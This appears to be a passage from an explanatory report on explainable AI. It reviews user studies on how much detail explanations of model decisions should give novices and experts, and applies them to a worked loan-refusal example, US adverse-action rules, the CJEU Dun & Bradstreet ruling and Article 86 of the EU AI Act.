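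A strict sufficient set is sound but far from complete, since it leaves out the weights and any other sufficient sets. Kulesza's result is a reason to show more than one set to readers who want to understand the lending model. It is weaker evidence about readers who only want to know what decided their own case, because the participants were trying to understand the whole system.

More complete explanations can also lead people to rely on a system too much. In a 2015 study of clinical decision support by Bussone and colleagues, cited in the reports of both alien experiments, overly detailed explanations increased trust but led to over-reliance. Short explanations, or none, prevented over-reliance but reduced trust. Medical software is often designed for highly trained users, so these results are a reason not to assume that experts can safely receive as much detail as possible.

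### People often prefer more detail

Blom, Singh and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable agency*, asked people to compare longer and shorter explanations of the same conclusion. The explanations came from a program that reasons about events at sea and in the weather, such as illegal fishing or a cyclone. Its full reasoning is too long for most users, so the researchers shortened it with three operations:

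- **Flatten logic** removes trivial logical steps and restatements of known facts.
- **Flatten rules** removes the general rules that connect the evidence to the conclusion.
- **Filter knowledge** removes background facts, such as normal temperatures or the boundaries of a fishing zone.

The researchers recruited 123 crowd workers through Amazon Mechanical Turk and kept the answers of 111, excluding those who gave nonsensical answers or took an unusually short or long time. Each participant played an analyst, saw six pairs of explanations, and rated every explanation for understanding, detail, satisfaction, completeness and trust.

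The longer explanation generally received higher ratings. But people saw little benefit in the trivial logical steps, and 65% of those who compared the full version with the flattened one said the full one added no helpful information. Background facts were useful only if they weren't obvious. In the heatwave example, participants saw no need to be told that 35 degrees is more than 24 or 25. In the example of an asthma outbreak during a thunderstorm, one participant found that the humidity level helped explain the conclusion.

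The rules connecting the evidence to the conclusion were the most useful addition. A list of conditions could seem disjointed until a rule explained why they produce fog. This suggests that a sufficient set may be easier to follow if it comes with the reason its facts are enough. For B, the bank could add that the default and the missing savings limit the total to at most 3 points, and approval requires 5.

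Earlier psychological research on length is also mixed. Blom and colleagues describe experiments by Tania Lombrozo in which people generally favoured simpler explanations of alien diseases, but chose the more probable explanation when they knew the probabilities, even if it was more complex. In a study of everyday explanations by Zemla and colleagues, people gave higher ratings to longer explanations that described more causes. Lombrozo's result suggests that readers may accept an extra fact if they can see how much it adds to the probability. However, her participants were judging which causes were likely, not whether a model's decision would stay the same.

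High ratings don't guarantee that an explanation helps people predict a model's output. Hase and Bansal's participants rated explanations from 1 to 7 and then predicted the model's output. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 was associated with a change in the share of correct predictions of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points. An explanation that combined several methods received some of the best ratings but didn't clearly improve predictions.

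In *Visual, Textual or Hybrid* (2021), Szymanski and colleagues found that lay users preferred visual explanations to textual ones but performed significantly worse with them. In the Anchors study, preference and performance mostly agreed. Of the 26 students, 21 preferred Anchors, and their predictions were usually more precise with it. Even the two who expected to be more precise with LIME were more precise with Anchors.

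### Expertise in AI

Abarca, Carvallo and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Without Code*, compared ten novices in machine learning with ten experts. All twenty used DashAI, a program for training models without writing code. It offers three kinds of explanation: a graph of how one feature affects the predictions, a ranking of features by importance, and a breakdown of a single prediction. The participants generated and interpreted these explanations, then answered questionnaires about satisfaction and trust.

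At least 80% of participants completed each explanation task. Novices rated the explanations higher overall, while experts were more critical of their detail and completeness. Abarca and colleagues conclude that the depth of an explanation should be adapted to the user's expertise.

The difference between the groups had a p-value of 0.082, so a gap at least this large would appear in about one study in twelve even if novices and experts did not differ. The analysis also split the average ratings into high and low at the median, which discards information. With only ten people in each group, a study has an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations, so it could easily miss a smaller one.

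The main problem is that both groups received the same explanations, which a larger sample would not fix. The experts' complaints suggest that they wanted more, but nobody tested whether a fuller explanation would have helped them or hindered the novices. The experts may simply have known enough to notice what was missing. In that case, the novices needed the missing information just as much, and their higher ratings would be a reason for concern.

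### Expertise in the subject

Someone can be an expert in machine learning or in the subject of a model's decisions, such as lending, without being an expert in both. Ford and Keane (2022), in *Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts*, isolated subject knowledge by testing the same people on familiar and unfamiliar material. Their 96 participants, recruited through the crowdsourcing site Prolific, were native English speakers from the United States, Britain and Ireland. They judged a neural network's readings of handwritten numerals, some in the digits used in English and others in those of Kannada, a script from southern India.

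Each participant saw 21 numerals of each kind, of which the network had read 12 correctly and 9 incorrectly. Every reading came with three similar training examples as an explanation. Participants rated how far they agreed with the reading and how helpful the explanation was. The percentages count agreement as judging the reading correct and disagreement as judging it wrong.

| | Familiar numerals | Unfamiliar numerals |
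|---|---|---|
| Correct readings recognised as correct | almost 100% | 90% |
| Errors recognised as errors | 77% | 43% |
| Time per correct reading | 11.5 s | 13.3 s |
| Time per error | 15.4 s | 15.4 s |
| Helpfulness for correct readings, out of 5 | 4.77 | 4.37 |
| Helpfulness for errors, out of 5 | 3.49 | 3.71 |

Unfamiliarity had a much larger effect on finding errors than on recognising correct readings. People missed most of the errors in Kannada, yet rated the explanations for those errors slightly more helpful than the ones for errors in familiar numerals. Ford and Keane suggest that newcomers may need information about how much a numeral can vary before it becomes a different one, which would make explanations for them longer.

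The study shows that knowledge of the subject makes a difference, but it can't show how much the explanations helped, because everyone received them. An earlier study by Kenny and colleagues, which used the familiar numerals, compared people who received such explanations with people who didn't. Those who received explanations still recognised the network's errors but judged these errors less wrong than the others did.

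*Are Explanations Helpful?* (Wang and Yin, 2021) compared four kinds of explanation on two tasks, predicting reoffending and predicting which trees grow in a forest. Participants felt they knew more about reoffending. The explanations had very different effects on the two tasks. On the forest task, many of them failed to improve people's understanding of the model, their awareness of its uncertainty or their judgement of when to trust it.

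Ford and Keane review other studies that support the same conclusion. In one by Bayer and colleagues, explanations increased trust among people who knew the subject but not among those who didn't. Dikmen and Burns gave non-experts an investment assistant that was sometimes wrong. Some also learned why each factor mattered, and this additional information helped them make fewer risky investments, sometimes against the assistant's advice. They trusted the assistant less than the others did.

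These results are a problem for the usual advice. People who knew little about AI were more satisfied with the same explanations than people who knew more about it, while people who knew little about the subject got less out of explanations and sometimes needed more information. A bank that classifies B only as a "novice" can't tell which result applies.

The one small comparison of subject experts and laypeople that varied the amount of detail found little difference between the two groups. Blom and colleagues repeated their study with five people from the defence industry, using only the events at sea. Like the crowd workers, the experts generally rated the longer explanations higher but disliked repetition and obvious steps. They didn't need the background facts, but most used the general rules to confirm what they already believed. One learned from a rule that "illegal fishing activities"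 need not involve any fish. Blom and colleagues acknowledge that five experts are too few for statistical conclusions and that their study measured preferences, not how useful the explanations were for making decisions.

### Who took part

User studies are expensive, so each one usually tests only a few settings and explanation methods, as Chen, Johnson and colleagues point out. Participants are often the people who are easiest to recruit. Both studies of Anchors used students with relevant training, which Hase and Bansal required because the explanations involve probabilities and approximations. The two studies therefore provide little evidence of how a typical loan applicant would use the rules Anchors produces.

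Crowd workers are a reasonable choice for the alien experiments, where anyone can find the answer by reading carefully. They are less suitable for studying a decision that matters to the reader. The people who rated explanations of illegal fishing had no vessels to inspect and lost nothing if an explanation was incomplete. An applicant who has just been refused a loan may read more carefully, or may look only for something to dispute.

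### An untested claim about closeness

None of these experiments varied closeness according to the reader, and no other experiment appears to have done so. Every rule in the Anchors study had the same precision target of 0.95. The alien rules always gave a definite answer, and the shortened explanations of events at sea were designed to support the same conclusion as the full ones. Kulesza and colleagues varied soundness and *COGAM* varied accuracy, both of which are related to closeness, but neither study was designed to compare what novices and experts need.

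The evidence for the claim that experts need a closer explanation is therefore indirect. It includes complaints about detail from ten machine-learning experts, but those complaints may not be about closeness. An expert who asks for more detail could want a second sufficient set, the weights, or the reason the facts are enough, and none of these changes how often the original set reproduces the decision.

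An experiment could test the claim with B's refusal. Some readers would see only the recent default and be told that 15 in 16 possible applicants who share it would be refused. Others would see the default and the missing savings and be told that all applicants who share both would be refused. The researchers would measure readers' knowledge of AI and of lending separately, then ask them to predict decisions about other applicants. They would have to deliberately include the exception, an applicant with a default who also has a steady income, a car, savings and no second loan. A random selection would contain few such cases, so the two groups could score almost the same even if one explanation was much more misleading.

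The sample would also have to be far larger than in most of these studies. Suppose the closer explanation raises accuracy from 70% to 80%. If each person makes one prediction, a study needs about 580 people to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement. It needs about 2,300 to have the same chance of detecting that experts gain 10 points more than novices. Asking each person for many predictions would reduce these numbers, but ten novices and ten experts would still be too few.

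## Writing the explanation for an applicant, a specialist and an auditor

After finding and checking the sets, a bank still has to put them into words. Applicant B, the loan officer who handles the file, and an auditor who checks the lending model might all read about B's refusal. The versions below describe the same decision but differ in how many facts they give and how closely those facts reproduce it.

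### Three versions of one refusal

The applicant's version uses one fact:

> We refused your application because you have a recent default. Our model refuses 15 of the 16 possible applicants who have one, compared with 24 of all 32 possible applicants.

These figures count each possible applicant once. The one exception is an applicant with a steady income, a car, savings and no second loan.

This version leaves out the missing savings, the missing car and the second loan, which could waste a lot of B's time. Without the default, B would have had 4 points and the bank would still have refused. If B waits for the default to drop off the record and then applies again with nothing else changed, the bank will refuse again. One more sentence prevents this: "Clearing the default would not have been enough by itself."

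The figure can also mislead B, because most people would read "15 of the 16" as a share of real applicants. In the population we used earlier, the bank refuses about 89% of applicants with a default. A real letter should give the share among real applicants.

The loan officer's version adds a second fact and makes the refusal certain:

> The application was refused because the applicant has a recent default and no savings. With these two facts, the applicant can reach at most 3 points, and approval requires 5, so no other answer could have changed the decision.

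This leaves out the three rival sets, which matter if one of the two facts is wrong. If B brings in a statement for a savings account that the bank had missed, the officer might expect an approval. But the total rises only to 3, and the default and the missing car still guarantee a refusal. If the credit register withdraws the default instead, the total rises to 4, which is still too low. B would get the loan only if both facts were corrected. Officers deal with corrections and appeals, so their version should add that correcting either fact alone would not change the decision.

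The auditor's version is a record that another person can check:

| Item | Entry for B |
|---|---|
| Model | approve if 5a + b − 3c + 2d − e ≥ 5 |
| Instance | a = 1, b = 0, c = 1, d = 0, e = 1 |
| Result | 1 point, refused |
| Minimal sufficient sets | {c, d}, {b, c}, {c, e}, {b, d, e} |
| Replacement rule | every combination of yes and no for the other features |
| Closeness | certain (δ = 1) |
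| Search | all 32 sets of features checked, so the list is complete |
| Shorter set | {c}, at 15/16, with each free feature equally likely to be yes or no; 3/4 with nothing held |

An auditor could misread the list of sets as a ranking of the inputs. The missing savings and the missing car each appear in two sets, although savings are worth twice as many points. Here the auditor can see that difference in the formula, but a bank can't print the formula of a large neural network, so the auditor would need access to the model itself. The list may also be incomplete, or much longer, as it was for the politician's voting record. If the search could not cover every set, the record should include the number of runs and a note that other sets may exist.

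The record also covers only one refusal. It can't show whether B really defaulted, or whether the bank treats one group of applicants worse than another.

### Opening a short answer into a fuller one

A bank can combine the three versions in a *layered* explanation, which starts with a short answer and lets the reader open more detail. B would first see the default, then the missing savings, then the full record. The bank wouldn't have to guess how much B knows or wants to know. Wallis and Shortliffe's medical prototype already worked partly like this, since users could ask for more detail after the first answer.

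Layers are easiest to follow when each one adds to the last. The applicant's set {c} is part of the officer's set {c, d}, so the second layer keeps everything in the first. A search that adds one feature at a time always produces nested sets like these. A search for the best set of each size could drop the first layer's fact from the second. It would then be better to keep that fact and accept slightly lower closeness.

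The third layer causes trouble even for B, because {b, d, e} guarantees the refusal without the default. A reader who stops at the first layer won't learn this. The writer should therefore treat each layer as the last one the reader will see, and the first layer should include anything that affects what the reader should do next.

In *Better Together?*, Schmude, Koesten and colleagues (2024) studied an explanation with levels of detail, made up of 36 questions and answers about an algorithm that estimates how likely job-seekers in Austria are to find work. The Austrian employment agency commissioned the algorithm but never used it on real cases. The answers covered the data and the system's details, use and context. The 43 participants, who had little or no expertise in AI, chose which answers to look at. Twelve worked alone and the rest worked in eight groups of three to five. They used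 the explanations to solve tasks and then decided whether the agency should deploy the system.

People working alone explored the explanations in more depth than the groups did and performed better on the tasks, although they missed having others to talk to. The groups used the explanations to reach a shared understanding and to find arguments for and against the system. This suggests that novices can use optional detail when they have a reason to, but it is weak evidence about a refused applicant at home, who has no researcher present and no task to complete. Everyone in the study also received the same modular design, so the results can't show whether layers work better than a single text of fixed length.

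Readers who stop early may also miss something, as the students who saw only the top row of Shitole and colleagues' attention graph did. Showing everything at once also has risks. Schmude and colleagues describe an experiment in which showing people the inside of a model improved their understanding in tests but made them feel they understood less. A later experiment with similar explanations had the opposite result, perhaps because one concerned student admissions and the other finance.

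A bank could record how many applicants open the further layers. It should also ask those who read only the first layer whether clearing the default would have got B the loan. If many answer yes, the first layer is too short, even if few people complain about it.

Schmude and colleagues also report from earlier research that novices value information about why an organisation uses a system and who is responsible for it. No sufficient set contains this information, so at least one layer of the explanation has to come from a source other than the model.

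### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

Regulation B, which implements the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders to give specific reasons for refusing credit. Telling applicants that they failed to reach a qualifying score isn't enough. *Comment for 1002.9*, part of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on these rules, requires lenders to disclose the "principal reasons" for a refusal. It sets no fixed number but states that more than four are unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must accurately describe factors that the lender actually considered or scored. They can be very brief. For example, a lender can give "length of residence" as a reason without saying that the period was too short.

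The commentary doesn't specify how closely the reasons must reproduce the decision, so the bank doesn't need to give the 15/16 or prove that its reasons guarantee the refusal. But a lender that uses a scoring system may not leave out any factor that was a principal reason. To select the reasons, the lender can find the factors on which the applicant scored furthest below the average, either of applicants who only just passed or of all applicants. The CFPB also accepts any other method that gives substantially similar results.

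We can apply both to B, counting every possible applicant once and taking a total of 5 or 6 points as "only just passed". Five possible applicants have such a total, and one of them has a default. Defaults therefore lower this group's totals by 0.6 points on average. B's default lowered B's total by 3 points, which is 2.4 more than the group's average.

| Fact about B | Points below applicants who only just passed | Points below all possible applicants |
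|---|---|---|
| recent default | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| no savings | 0.8 | 1.0 |
| no car | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| second open loan | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| steady income | 0 | none (2.5 above) |

Both methods put the default first and the savings second, so {c, d} matches the top of each list. The default alone leaves out the savings. The set {b, d, e} leaves out the default, so a bank that sent it to B would probably break the rule even though it could prove the set was sufficient. The commentary doesn't define how large a factor must be to count as principal. Listing all four adverse facts is the safest choice and stays within the suggested maximum.

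Larger models make this harder. A lender that cut the 251 facts of the 1,000-feature model to four would lose the guarantee, so a delta-sufficient set suits this duty better than a strict one.

A replacement rule that uses conditional draws can also cause a violation, because it can give credit to an answer that the model ignores, and the reasons must relate only to factors that the system scored. Grouping features is also risky. If a lender treats the whole credit report as one feature, "credit report" may be sufficient for a refusal, but the CFPB requires the lender to name what was in the report, such as delinquent debts.

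Some lenders automatically refuse an applicant when a single factor is present, such as a bankruptcy, and they must then disclose that factor. In the loan model, the lack of a steady income is such a factor, so it is always a minimum sufficient set for an applicant it applies to. But if the applicant also has a default and no savings, those two facts are sufficient too, and the deletion algorithm might return them instead. A lender should therefore test for automatic factors first.

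### The EU ruling on automated credit assessments

In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union considered the case of a customer who wanted a mobile phone contract for €10 a month. The operator refused because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. According to the Austrian court that heard her case, the information she received suggested that her credit was very good.

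That court had appointed an expert, who thought the agency should disclose the customer's data, the mathematical formula, the value it had given her for each factor and the ranges of data that received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores from the six months before and after hers, so that the customer could check the information.

The Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that, under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), people subject to a fully automated decision have a right to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. The main purpose of this right is to let them contest the decision, so the explanation must be concise and easy to understand. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step meets that standard. The judges suggested that the Austrian court hearing the case could accept a statement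 of how far different data would have changed the result.

B's set {c, d} is concise. It would also avoid the mismatch in the Austrian case, because a set that is sufficient for a refusal can't come from a calculation that approves the applicant. This holds only if the bank tests the model that made the decision.

The set of two facts also gives applicants too little information. They must be able to understand which of their data the lender used, and the loan model uses all five answers, including the income that counted in B's favour. The court's non-binding press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that they should understand how the lender used the data, which the two facts don't fully explain either.

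The judges themselves suggest a counterfactual, and a sufficient set can be a poor substitute for one. Suppose an applicant is like B but has no steady income. The missing income guarantees the refusal, so it is a complete and minimal explanation. But if this applicant found steady work, their application would match B's, which the bank also refused. An explanation that gave only the income would leave out everything else the applicant had to change to get approved.

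The ruling also means that the bank needs the auditor's version, with the full record, even if B never reads it. If a company believes that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which decides how much the applicant may see. EU countries can't make a general rule that denies access to trade secrets.

### Article 86 of the AI Act

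Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation from the organisation, such as a bank, that uses an AI system. The right covers decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in Annex III. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the person must consider it harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The trade association Leaseurope notes that systems for evaluating people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

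The bank must give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it. The GDPR right concerns fully automated decisions, so this one is likely to matter most when a loan officer makes the final decision with the model's help.

The default and the missing savings would be a reasonable account of the main elements of the decision, but they don't describe the system's role. The bank would have to add whether the officer could overrule the model. Analysis of the model could not find any reasons the officer had of their own, such as a doubtful document, and the bank would have to include those too.

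It is less clear when people can use this right. Under the current text, reproduced in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the Act generally applies from 2 August 2026, and Article 86 isn't among the exceptions, so it already applies. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act in July, postponed the rules that classify Annex III systems as high-risk, and the requirements for them, until 2 December 2027.

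A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk before that date, so Article 86 would not yet apply to any. An applicant could reply that the article refers to systems listed in Annex III, which already exists. The text doesn't settle the question. Another provision exempts systems already in use before the high-risk rules take effect from the Act, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. (Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline in 2030.) A bank that keeps an old model unchanged might therefore remain outside Article 86 even after December 2027.

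### A fuller letter to B

A bank could cover most of what these rules ask for in one letter:

> We refused your application. Our software based this decision on five facts: your income, car ownership, recent defaults, savings and other open loans. Your steady income counted in your favour. Your recent default counted most against you, followed by your lack of savings. Having no car and having a second open loan also counted against you. Without the default, we would have approved the loan if you had met any one of three conditions: having savings, having a car or having no second loan. With the default, you would have needed to meet all three. If any of these facts is wrong, or you want a person to review the decision, please contact us.

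The letter lists all four adverse facts in the order the CFPB's methods give. It names the data, explains the software's role and describes the changes that would have led to a different result. It is far from minimal, but B can read it in under a minute.

It also contains no probabilities. It doesn't need any for the 16 applicants with a steady income, because the two sentences about what B would have needed give the model's decision for all of them. Few larger models will reduce to a rule that short. A bank whose model doesn't could still list the adverse facts and the easiest changes it had found, and tell the applicant that there may be others.
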